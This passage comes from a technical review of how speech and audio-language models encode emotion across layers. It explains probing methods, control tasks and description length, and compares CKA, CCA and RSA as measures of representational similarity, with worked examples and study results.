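Logistic regression is a linear probe because it only computes a weighted sum of the representation's entries. It can't represent a rule such as "a high value in one entry indicates anger only if the value in another is low". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can, because it first computes intermediate units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative.

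Some probes that papers call "linear" are nonlinear. Those in *Decoding Emotions* (Singh and Gupta, 2023) and Giordano and colleagues have 128 intermediate units, which means about 131,000 weights before the output layer when each vector has 1,024 entries. Readers should check the description of a probe before comparing its score with that of a logistic regression.

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple or powerful, and Belinkov (2021) reviews both positions in *Probing Classifiers*. Some prefer the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Others prefer simple probes because a powerful one may work out the emotion itself from information that any layer would contain. The two groups are partly answering different questions. Someone comparing layers usually wants to know how accessible the emotion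 is at each one, and a linear probe measures that more directly.

In practice, an MLP probe may add little over a linear one. Koduru and colleagues compared linear probes with an MLP of 256 units at 19 layers of four audio models, and the MLP was never meaningfully better. They conclude that their linear probes recover nearly as much information as any probe could. Their test doesn't establish this, because a different network, more recordings or a probe that reads activations before averaging might recover more.

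Instead of probing layers separately, a researcher can train one probe on a mixture of them:

h = α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + … + α₂₄h₂₄

Giordano and colleagues use this form for encoders with 24 Transformer layers, where h₀ is the output of the filters before them. The weights α are positive, add up to 1, and are learned together with the probe. They can mislead if treated as a layer profile. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so the probe can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its performance. A layer with large activations may also need only a small weight to contribute a lot.

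Singh and Gupta found that a single well-chosen layer beat the mixture on all seven of their datasets when both used the same type of probe. The single layer made 32% fewer errors on average, and the gain was largest on the smallest datasets, where the mixture had little data to learn from. If they chose the best layer using the test recordings, that could explain some of the advantage.

### Control tasks for whole recordings

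A probe can score well by memorising its training data, even if the activations don't represent the property of interest. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a text model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "run" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these assignments only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

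Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was far better at memorising the random labels. Reducing the MLP from 1,000 intermediate units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

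Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which the probe uses as a shortcut to its part of speech.

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Emotion in speech raises the same problem. Giving each recording its own random label doesn't work, because a test recording's label has no connection to the training data. With six emotions, every probe would score about 17% however well it memorised, so subtracting this score would not show which probes rely on memorisation.

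The random labels must be tied to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as the sentence being spoken. In CREMA-D, where actors read 12 sentences in six emotions, a researcher could randomly assign each emotion to two sentences. Every recording of one sentence might then be labelled "sad", even when the actor sounds angry. The probe is trained on some actors and tested on the rest, who read the same 12 sentences. A high score means the probe recognised the sentences and memorised their labels.

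If a probe scores 65% on real emotions and 90% on this control, its selectivity is −25 points, but this doesn't invalidate the 65%. The sentences in CREMA-D don't predict the real emotions, so the probe can't have used them. The control does show that the same probe could easily use the words in a corpus such as IEMOCAP. Almost any probe can easily memorise twelve labels, so the 350 sentences per language in ESD would be a better test of whether an MLP memorises more than a linear probe.

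The researcher can instead assign random labels to speakers. In the English half of ESD, each of the five emotions would go to two of the ten speakers. The same speakers must then appear in training and test, so the researcher holds out sentences. The emotion probe's original score came from unseen speakers, so it needs a new score on this split before the control's score can be subtracted from it. If a split holds out both speakers and sentences, both controls can only score at chance, and they are unnecessary because memorising speakers or sentences can't help on the real task either.

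Whichever version they use, researchers should average over several random assignments, because any one of them might happen to resemble the real labels. They can also shuffle the labels of individual recordings many times to measure how far above chance a probe can score by luck, which matters in a corpus as small as 72 recordings.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran the part-of-speech control on the text model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Logistic regression scored 48.8% on the control with the trained model's activations and 35.8% with the random copy's. For speech, this means that a layer rich in information about words will get a low selectivity on the sentence control even if a probe can read the emotion in the voice just as well there. Selectivity is therefore most useful alongside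 raw accuracy.

The random copy also serves as the untrained baseline for the real task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an MLP predicted parts of speech from it with 47.9% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common one. Using the trained model raised the MLP's accuracy to 94.0%. But in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3%, almost the same as the trained second layer. The clear difference was in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. A layer profile for emotion should therefore include a second curve from an untrained copy of the model.

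### Measuring how easily a probe learns

Two layers can give the same final accuracy even if a probe needs 50 recordings to learn from one and 1,000 to learn from the other. Description-length probing, introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), captures this difference by measuring both how well a probe performs and how much effort it takes to reach that performance.

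Suppose two people have the activations of 1,000 recordings, but only one has the emotion labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With four emotions and no other information, each label takes 2 bits, or 2,000 bits in total. If the activations help predict the labels, the message can be shorter. A label to which a probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit.

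There are two standard ways to calculate the description length, according to *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). The variational method adds the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed for the labels it fails to predict. The online method is easier to run with an ordinary probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression, and the sender and receiver train the same probe on it. They use the probe to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent.

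The table shows an invented example with two layers.

| Block | Recordings | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total bits | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,250 |

By the last block, the probes predict equally well, so comparing their final accuracy would probably show no difference. Layer A has the shorter code because its probe learned the pattern from fewer examples, which suggests that emotion is a more prominent pattern in that layer.

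Voita and Titov report that description length is more stable than accuracy when the probe's settings change. In speech, description length also depends on how the researcher orders the recordings. If every block contains all the speakers, the probe can save bits by learning how each of them sounds when angry. Putting new speakers in each block avoids this. The order has to be the same for every layer.

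### Layer profiles from 2023 to 2026

Singh and Gupta probed every layer of eight versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, using datasets in six languages. The probes read emotion best from the middle layers and worst from the first and last. This seemed to conflict with an earlier study, which had found prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, only in the initial layers.

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 encoders for emotion and simpler properties. Pitch was easiest to read at layer 0 or 1 in every model, and tempo mostly in the later layers. Emotion was easiest to read somewhere in between for most models. Recognising emotion probably requires combining several acoustic cues over time, which the shallowest layers haven't yet done.

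The table gives the layer with the highest emotion accuracy for the main models. Singh and Gupta's column shows the range over their seven datasets.

| Model | Transformer layers | Singh and Gupta | Chiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 2–8 | 5 |
| HuBERT Base | 12 | 1–7 | 6 |
| WavLM Base | 12 | not tested | 6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 5–16 | 17 |
| HuBERT Large | 24 | 5–22 | 14 |
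| WavLM Large | 24 | not tested | 11 |

Emotion information generally peaks in the middle layers, but the exact peak for a given model can vary between corpora. HuBERT Large peaked at layer 5 on a Persian corpus and layer 22 on IEMOCAP. Both results used the same type of probe, so the difference must come from the recordings. Peaks on the Persian corpus were generally shallow, with seven of the eight models peaking at layer 8 or earlier. Peaks were less consistent on IEMOCAP, where wav2vec 2.0 Large peaked at layer 7, far from HuBERT Large's layer 22.

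Chance must explain some of the variation in which layer scores best. The German corpus EMO-DB has 535 recordings by ten speakers, so a test set of one fifth contains only about 107 recordings from two speakers. Four models reached 100% on it, at layers ranging from 7 to 15. When several layers score at or near the maximum, picking the best one is close to arbitrary.

The peak layers in the profile from Chiu and colleagues could partly reflect where the encoders represent the recording conditions or the speaker, rather than emotion. About 84% of the recordings come from two corpora of ordinary reading, all labelled "natural", and the emotional speech comes from five other corpora, so a probe could get most of its accuracy by recognising the corpus. They also split the training data at random, so the same speakers appear on both sides of the split. Models trained only to tell speakers apart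 scored between 90% and 94% on emotion in the validation data, while the speech encoders scored between 91% and 96% at their peaks.

Training objectives seem to affect the last layers most. Singh and Gupta found that versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT fine-tuned for transcription always had lower emotion accuracy in their final layers than versions without this training. Whisper also learns from transcripts, yet Koduru and colleagues found that its late encoder layers gave the best results for speaking style. This is probably because Whisper has a separate decoder to produce the text, whereas the fine-tuned encoders use a simple output layer that must predict the transcript directly from the last layer, which leaves less room there for other information. The comparison is imperfect, however, because speaking styles such as whispering are easier to hear than many emotions.

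The peak layer is hard to predict from a model's training objective, as UniSpeech-SAT shows. This relative of HuBERT is trained with an emphasis on differences between speakers. Its smallest version peaked at layer 11 of 12, as would be expected if the training preserved information about the voice into the late layers. But its large version peaked at layer 9 of 24, earlier than any other large model that Chiu and colleagues tested.

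*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest layer-by-layer profile for audio-language models. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations at the audio positions in the 28-layer decoders of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, then trained linear probes for age, gender and emotion. Accuracy was high from layer 0 to layer 6, dropped at layer 7 and declined almost to chance by the last layer. Probes for what the speaker wanted the device to do, such as turning on a light, became more accurate at layer 7, which makes it less likely that deeper activations are simply harder for any probe to read. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training that rewards the content of speech and suppresses differences between speakers.

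Yang and colleagues' result agrees with the finding in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* that accuracy for the emotion in the voice falls with depth. However, Koduru and colleagues found that accuracy for speaking style stays nearly flat across the decoder of Qwen2-Audio. The models differ, so both results may be right. The disagreement could also come from Yang and colleagues' sample size, which was 100 recordings per category for activation vectors with 3,584 entries. If the variation related to emotion shrinks relative to other variation in the activations, a probe trained on so few examples can fall to chance accuracy even though the information is still there.

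It is harder to explain why Zhao and colleagues found emotion-sensitive neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni as deep as layers 19 to 22, where Yang and colleagues' probes had lost most of their accuracy. Pooling could explain the difference, because by those layers attention may have copied the emotion information from the audio positions to the text positions that follow, and an average over audio positions would miss it. The difference could also come from the words, since Yang and colleagues used recordings with neutral content, whereas Zhao and colleagues' datasets include dialogue in which the words also reveal the emotion. Probing the last text position with neutral sentences would help decide between these explanations.

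### Why accuracy can rise while information cannot

When a probe is more accurate at layer 12 than at layer 6, it is natural to think that the model has added information about emotion in between. But layer 12 computes its activations entirely from those of earlier layers, so it can't know anything about the recording that layer 6 did not. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If Y is the emotion label, H the complete set of activations at one stage and B the output that a later stage computes from H alone, then

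I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; H)

Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It never increases from one stage to the next.

A probe's accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even when the later layer contains less information. Suppose that one entry of a layer is 0 for neutral recordings (half of the data), −1 for whispered emotional ones (a quarter) and +1 for shouted emotional ones (a quarter). A linear probe on this entry can only split the values at one threshold. If it labels everything above 0.5 as emotional, it misses the whispered recordings and scores 75%. If the next layer takes the absolute value of this entry, all emotional recordings have the value 1 and the probe scores 100%, although this layer no longer distinguishes whispering from shouting.

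In a system built by Hsu and colleagues, a bottleneck between two models makes emotion easier to read. They connected a Whisper encoder to the language model Qwen2.5-7B through a bridge. For each short stretch of sound, the bridge chooses 16 of the 152,064 tokens in the language model's vocabulary and passes on only a weighted average of their vectors. They kept Whisper frozen and trained the bridge on transcription, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning tasks.

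They then trained logistic regression probes on 2,063 recordings from eight emotional corpora and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The most frequent emotion accounts for 23.7% of the recordings. A probe on averaged Whisper activations reached 57.6% accuracy. A probe given only how often the bridge chose each of 1,000 common tokens reached 63.3%, and one on the bridge's averaged output reached 66.8%. The bridge encoded emotion in unrelated tokens such as "CSS" and "foundation", and words for emotions were among the chosen tokens in only 0.08% of cases.

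The nine-point increase reflects easier access to information already in Whisper's activations, since the bridge has no other source of information about the sound. There are two likely causes. First, training with emotion labels taught the bridge to separate emotions in a way that a linear probe can read. Second, the bridge processes short stretches of sound before the researchers average them. Averaging Whisper's activations directly may destroy patterns that the bridge would already have converted into a choice of tokens. The inequality doesn't rule out this loss, because it compares the bridge's output with the full sequence of activations rather than their average. A probe that reads Whisper's activations stretch by stretch would show how much each cause contributes.

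The comparison also favours the bridge because Hsu and colleagues split their data by recording when they trained the bridge, so it could learn from other labelled recordings of the speakers in the probe's test set. Using different speakers to train and test the probe doesn't remove this advantage. The bridge's lead over Whisper might be smaller on speakers it wasn't trained on.

When a probe's accuracy falls from one layer to the next, the model may have discarded information about emotion or only made it harder for the probe to read. If accuracy recovers at a deeper layer, the inequality implies that the layers with low accuracy still contained the information, provided that nothing else, such as a prompt that differs between emotions, could have supplied the answer.

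### What a probe cannot show

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe's training doesn't involve the model's output. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which a linguistic property was the same in every example a text model trained on, so it was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) makes a similar point about speech recognition models and treats probe scores only as a measure of linear accessibility.

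A peak in the profile also doesn't identify a unique location. Each Transformer layer adds its result to its input, so information that enters early can remain readable in many later layers. The best layer is often only a point or two ahead of its neighbours, and using a different corpus or type of label can change which layer is best. The probe's weights don't identify a unique set of entries within a layer either, because activations contain a lot of redundancy and probes with quite different weights can be equally accurate.

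A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. The probe may have been trained on too few recordings, averaging may have removed a brief sob, or the layer may encode emotion in a way that a linear probe can't read. A successful probe at a deeper layer can reveal that the information was present, because the deeper layer computes from the earlier layer's output. The last layer has no deeper layer to check, so researchers who find chance accuracy there should try more recordings, other token positions and a nonlinear probe before they conclude that the model has discarded the speaker's emotion.

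## Comparing representations with CKA and related measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations. It can show, for example, whether recordings that lie close together in layer 6 also lie close together in layer 12. Unlike a probe, which predicts a label from one layer at a time, CKA needs no training and usually no labels.

### Deriving linear CKA

Suppose a researcher has n recordings and their averaged activations from two layers. The matrix X has one row per recording and one column per entry of the first layer. Y holds the second layer's activations for the same recordings in the same order, and may have a different number of columns. The researcher subtracts each column's mean and computes two tables of dot products:

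K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

The entry Kᵢⱼ is large and positive if recordings i and j differ from the average recording in the same direction, and negative if they differ in opposite directions. Both tables are n × n regardless of layer width, so a layer of width 768 can be compared with one of width 1,280.

To compare the tables, the researcher multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. This sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives the formula that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks:

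CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between K and L, if we treat each table as one long list of numbers. The numerator is a square, so the score can't be negative, and it reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

Linear CKA doesn't change when all the activations are rotated, multiplied by a constant, or shifted by the same vector. Rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, so XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ and K stays the same. Multiplying by a constant changes K and its norm by the same factor, which cancels. Subtracting the column means removes any vector added to every row. Rescaling columns separately, as researchers usually do before training a probe, does change CKA, so a paper should report whether the columns were rescaled.

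### Five comparisons that share the name

| Comparison | What the matching rows are | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with layer | The same recording in two layers | Where does the arrangement of recordings change? |
| Before with after fine-tuning | The same recording in two copies of a model | How much did training rearrange this layer? |
| One corpus with another | Nothing, unless the researcher finds a way to pair them | None, without a pairing |
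| Two emotions | The same sentence spoken in each emotion | Does the emotion change how sentences relate to each other? |
| Activations with emotion labels | A recording and its label | How far does the layer group recordings by emotion? |

Only the comparison with labels directly measures how a layer's representations relate to emotion. If CKA between neighbouring layers drops sharply at layer 7, the pattern of similarities between recordings changes there, but the change could concern words, speakers or loudness. Likewise, a low score between a layer before and after fine-tuning on emotion shows that the layer changed, but a researcher needs a probe or the labels to find out whether the change concerns emotion.

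Comparing corpora is the most doubtful use of CKA, because CKA needs paired items and recording 17 in an English corpus has no counterpart in a Mandarin one. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), which studies models that estimate pulse from video, defines a CKA score across two datasets and warns that the mismatch in data may dilute the signal. If recordings are paired arbitrarily, the score mostly reflects the number of recordings and the spread of their activations. Averaging the recordings for each emotion and pairing the averages across corpora would be meaningful, but it would leave only one row per emotion.

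### Three sentences in two emotions

The comparison between emotions does not test whether emotion is decodable. A small example with three sentences and two activation entries shows why.

| Sentence | Neutral | Angry, shifted | Angry, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (6, 5) | (−1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (5, 6) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (4, 4) | (1, 0) |

The shifted angry vectors are the neutral ones plus (5, 5). CKA subtracts the column means, which turns them back into the neutral vectors, so CKA between the two sets is exactly 1. Yet the line x + y = 5 separates the emotions perfectly, because the two entries add up to at most 1 for the neutral recordings and at least 8 for the angry ones.

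The swapped angry vectors are the same three points as the neutral ones, with sentences 1 and 3 exchanged. For the neutral vectors, XᵀX has the entries 2, 1, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 10. YᵀY is the same matrix because the points are the same. YᵀX has the entries −2, −1, −1 and 1, whose squares add up to 7, so CKA is 7/(√10 × √10) = 0.7. This time, no classifier can tell the emotions apart, because every point belongs to one neutral and one angry recording.

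The other two combinations are also possible. If the angry vectors equal the neutral ones, CKA is 1 and the emotion isn't decodable. Adding (5, 5) to the swapped vectors leaves CKA at 0.7 but makes the emotion perfectly decodable. CKA between emotions therefore doesn't determine whether emotion is decodable. This is how Koduru and colleagues could find that sentences were arranged almost identically across speaking styles, even though a probe could distinguish the styles.

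Comparing activations with labels works better here. The researcher puts all six recordings into X and replaces L with a table that has 1 where two recordings share an emotion and 0 elsewhere. CKA with this table is 0.93 for the shifted vectors and 0 for the swapped ones.

This use is older than the comparison of network layers. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, used the score to choose between ways of measuring similarity before training a classifier. Across five datasets, the score's correlation with the resulting performance was between 0.94 and 1.00. Without centring, the correlation on one dataset was −0.45. Cortes and colleagues also proved that a good predictor exists whenever the centred score is high. A low score doesn't rule out a good predictor, because a layer can encode emotion in a direction with too little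 variance to affect the score much.

### Too few recordings for the number of dimensions

Two unrelated sets of activations should score close to 0, but with few recordings and many dimensions they can score close to 1. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give an approximation for matrices of independent random numbers. If both have P columns and N rows, it reduces to

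CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

The standard estimator of linear CKA gives high scores to unrelated representations when there are few recordings. For two sets of independent Gaussian features with 1,280 dimensions each, the size of a large Whisper layer, the score is about 0.95 with 72 recordings, 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.11 with 10,000.

The cause is the diagonal of K and L, which holds each recording's dot product with itself. These entries are never negative, so they add to the total even if the two sets have nothing in common. The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonal to zero and centres the remaining entries differently:

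K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + s/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Here rᵢ is the sum of row i and s is the sum of the whole table, both excluding the diagonal. The researcher treats L the same way and takes the cosine between the new tables as before. Scores now range from −1 to 1 and average about 0 for unrelated data. The method needs at least four recordings, because with three every K̃ᵢⱼ is zero.

Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare brain scans of three people viewing 720 images with layer activations from image-recognition networks, then shuffled the images so that scans and activations no longer matched. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly but reduced debiased CKA to zero. Only debiased CKA reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers. Its values were small even for correctly matched data, so readers can't judge debiased scores by the standards for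 ordinary CKA.

Shuffling also provides a baseline for any CKA score. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, recomputes CKA, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the true score is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the two sets arrange the recordings alike. The mean over all possible shuffles also has an exact formula:

mean shuffled CKA = √(d_X d_Y) / (n − 1)

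Here d is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the activations. It is roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary. In real layers this number is far smaller than the number of entries, so the bias in CKA is smaller than for random numbers. With 72 recordings, the baseline is 0.28 if d = 20 in both layers and 0.56 if d = 40. CKA can therefore rise with depth only because activations in deeper layers spread over more directions.

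In the three-sentence example, the neutral vectors have d = 1.6, so the baseline is 0.8. Of the six possible orders, two give a CKA of 1 and four give 0.7. The lowest possible score for these points is therefore 0.7, which looks like moderate similarity, and a random order would give a perfect score a third of the time.

The right way to shuffle depends on the question. Shuffling all rows also breaks up the grouping by speaker, so two layers that both group recordings by speaker will score above this baseline even if they share nothing else. Shuffling only within each speaker keeps that grouping in the baseline. For the comparison with labels, researchers shuffle the emotion labels, ideally within each speaker and sentence. Six recordings are too few even without this restriction, because two of the 20 ways to label three of them angry reproduce the true grouping. A random shuffle therefore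 has at least a 10% chance of matching the true labels' score.

CKA needs more recordings to give stable scores when the dot product is replaced with an RBF kernel, a similarity measure that emphasises close neighbours. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports stable linear CKA scores with 10,000 images, while scores from a narrow RBF kernel were still slightly more variable with 30,000. Most corpora of acted emotional speech have fewer than 10,000 recordings.

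### Dominant directions and outliers

Even with enough recordings, a few directions can determine the score. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in terms of the principal directions of X and Y:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼρᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

The variances along these directions are λᵢ in X and μⱼ in Y, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the recordings' positions along the two. CKA weights each match by the product of its two variances. Suppose a layer has a variance of 100 along a direction that distinguishes sentences and 1 along a direction that distinguishes two emotions. If a later layer keeps the sentence direction and replaces the emotion direction with noise of the same variance, CKA between the two layers is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though the accuracy of an emotion probe would fall from perfect to chance.

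The comparison with labels has the same problem. In the earlier layer, where the emotion is perfectly decodable, CKA with the emotion labels is only 0.01. A researcher who finds a low score should therefore train a probe before concluding that the layer lacks emotion information.

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that CKA can fall sharply even when little of importance has changed. The paper derives the effect of moving the activations of some items together in one direction while the rest stay in place. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and altered activations falls to a limit that is usually low, even if a linear classifier can still separate the groups well.

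In the three-sentence example, if angry and neutral recordings have the same vectors in an early layer and a later layer adds (5, 5) to the angry ones only, CKA between the layers is 0.08 with all six recordings in each matrix. The same shift left CKA at 1 when the two matrices held one emotion each, because it applied to every row of one matrix. A low score between layers could therefore mean that the model rearranged all the vectors, or that it shifted one emotion's vectors and left the rest unchanged.

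In an image-recognition network, Davari and colleagues moved the activations of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved activations dropped almost to 0, although a single linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both. Moving the activations of just one image out of 10,000 also greatly lowered CKA, but they had to be moved very far. Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen between its layers, such as high similarity between all of them. Its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%.

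Davari and colleagues add that many applications may never encounter such changes, and nobody normally trains a speech model to manipulate its CKA scores. Outliers are a more realistic worry, because a distorted recording or a sudden scream could have activations far from all the others. Recomputing the score with each recording left out in turn is a worthwhile check. Nearest-neighbour measures offer another, since moving one recording changes few of the other recordings' neighbours. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, recommend these measures for questions about local structure.

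### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives directions with little variance as much weight as those with a lot. It finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that have the highest possible correlation across the recordings. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the usual score is the average of these correlations. In the example where noise replaced the emotion direction, the correlations are 1 for the sentence direction and 0 for the other, so CCA gives 0.5 where CKA gave 0.9999.

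This sensitivity arises because CCA ignores more kinds of change in the activations than CKA does. Stretching or skewing the activations doesn't change the CCA score, as long as the change is reversible. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property becomes useless when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are items. With 72 recordings and 1,280 dimensions, CCA can find perfectly matching weighted sums in any two layers, even unrelated ones.

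Two common variants of CCA are singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which first discards the directions with the least variance, and projection-weighted CCA, which weights correlations by how much of the activations they account for. Kornblith and colleagues tested all these measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, the most similar layer in another network should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified this layer 99.3% of the time, and the CCA variants did so at most 15.1% of the time. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, where every measure did reasonably well, so the result is weaker evidence for preferring CKA in speech encoders.

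### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain activity across people, species and models. The researcher computes the distance between the layer's activation vectors for every pair of recordings, often as 1 minus their correlation. The researcher then correlates these distances, often by rank, with distances for the same pairs from another source. CKA compares tables of dot products in much the same way.

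The second list can also come from listeners' ratings. If listeners have rated every recording for valence and arousal, the researcher can treat the two ratings as coordinates and measure the distances between recordings. A positive correlation means that recordings with similar ratings tend to lie close together in the layer. This comparison uses more of the information in the ratings than one based on categories, which treats anger as equally different from joy and from sadness.

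However, a combined valence-arousal distance can be misleading. Suppose anger, joy, sadness and calm lie at the corners of a square, two units apart on each scale, and a layer represents only arousal.

| Pair | Valence-arousal distance | Distance in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and joy | 2 | 0 |
| Anger and sadness | 2 | 2 |
| Anger and calm | 2.8 | 2 |
| Joy and sadness | 2.8 | 2 |
| Joy and calm | 2 | 2 |
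| Sadness and calm | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.5 even though the layer carries no information about valence, so it could be mistaken for evidence that the layer represents both scales. Testing each scale separately reveals the lack of valence information, with a correlation of 1 for arousal and −0.5 for valence.

Researchers can also ask listeners how similar the emotion sounds in two recordings. This avoids choosing scales in advance and can capture distinctions that neither valence nor arousal describes, such as the difference between anger and fear. But 72 recordings form 2,556 pairs, so each listener can usually rate only some of them. Listeners also disagree, so a layer can't be expected to match their average much better than they match each other. The agreement between one listener and the average of the rest is a useful reference point.

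Speakers and sentences can dominate these distances, as they dominate CKA. One remedy is to use only pairs that differ in both speaker and sentence, so that a shared voice or shared words can't make two recordings more similar. Another is to include similarity in speaker, words and loudness as further predictors in a regression. For a significance test, the researcher must shuffle the recordings and rebuild all the pairs, because 2,556 pairs from 72 recordings are far from independent.

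### What speech studies have measured

Papers on speech models describe quite different calculations as layer similarity, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Study | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Pasad and colleagues | Projection-weighted CCA | Layers of wav2vec 2.0 with each other, with a fine-tuned copy and with outside features |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Cosine similarity | An English and a Mandarin corpus, within each layer and emotion |
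| Koduru and colleagues | CKA | The same sentences in different speaking styles |
| Yang and colleagues (distillation) | Linear CKA, plain and weighted | Moments of one recording in a large and a small model |

Pasad and colleagues had enough data to use CCA safely in 2021. They compared layers on about 150,000 short frames of speech, far more than the 1,024 dimensions of the larger model's representations, and their scores typically varied by less than 0.02 across four samples. Before fine-tuning, the last layers became more similar to the input again. Fine-tuning for transcription removed this effect, which fits their explanation that the model's original training task causes it.

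Their work has no emotion labels, but it shows in which layers an emotion probe is most at risk of relying on words. Similarity to GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text, was highest around layers 7 and 8 of the small model and 14 to 16 of the large one trained on 60,000 hours. These are middle layers, where probes also tend to predict emotion most accurately. If the words in a corpus predict the emotion, part of the probes' higher accuracy in these layers could come from word meaning.

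In *A Layer-Anchoring Strategy for Enhancing Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), Upadhyay, Busso and Lee compared MSP-Podcast with BIIC-Podcast, a corpus of Taiwanese Mandarin. They computed the cosine similarity between the two corpora's activations for each of four emotions. For WavLM, similarity was highest in the late layers, especially layer 11, and for Whisper, in layers 1 to 5.

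The pattern was the same for all four emotions, which suggests that it may have little to do with emotion. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so if all speech shares a large common component in some layer, any two sets of recordings will have high cosine similarity there, whatever the speakers feel or say.

Upadhyay and colleagues then trained an emotion classifier on the English corpus and tested it on the Mandarin one, adding a penalty for differences between the corpora in selected layers. Using the most similar WavLM layers gave a balanced accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 58.0% for the least similar layers and between 57.2% and 58.9% for three random selections. Results for Whisper followed the same pattern, with the least similar layers again doing about as well as random ones. The similarity scores may therefore have helped to find good layers, but not to identify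 bad ones.

More recent work uses CKA to train models as well as to analyse them. *Attention-Weighted Centered Kernel Alignment for Knowledge Distillation in Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model with 1.1 billion parameters to imitate the 8.4-billion-parameter Qwen2-Audio at recognising emotion. The two models' projector outputs have different widths, so the student can't copy the teacher's values directly. Instead, the training penalises 1 − CKA between the two sets of outputs. A weighted version gives more influence to the moments the teacher attends to most when it produces the emotion label.

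The rows in this calculation are the audio tokens of a single recording. Plain CKA subtracts their average, which is the vector that mean pooling produces and most probes use. The penalty therefore encourages the student to preserve how moments within a recording relate to each other, but doesn't directly require it to separate angry recordings from sad ones.

It still improved emotion recognition. The table shows balanced accuracy for students that all learned from the teacher's output probabilities as well.

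| Training | IEMOCAP | RAVDESS | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|
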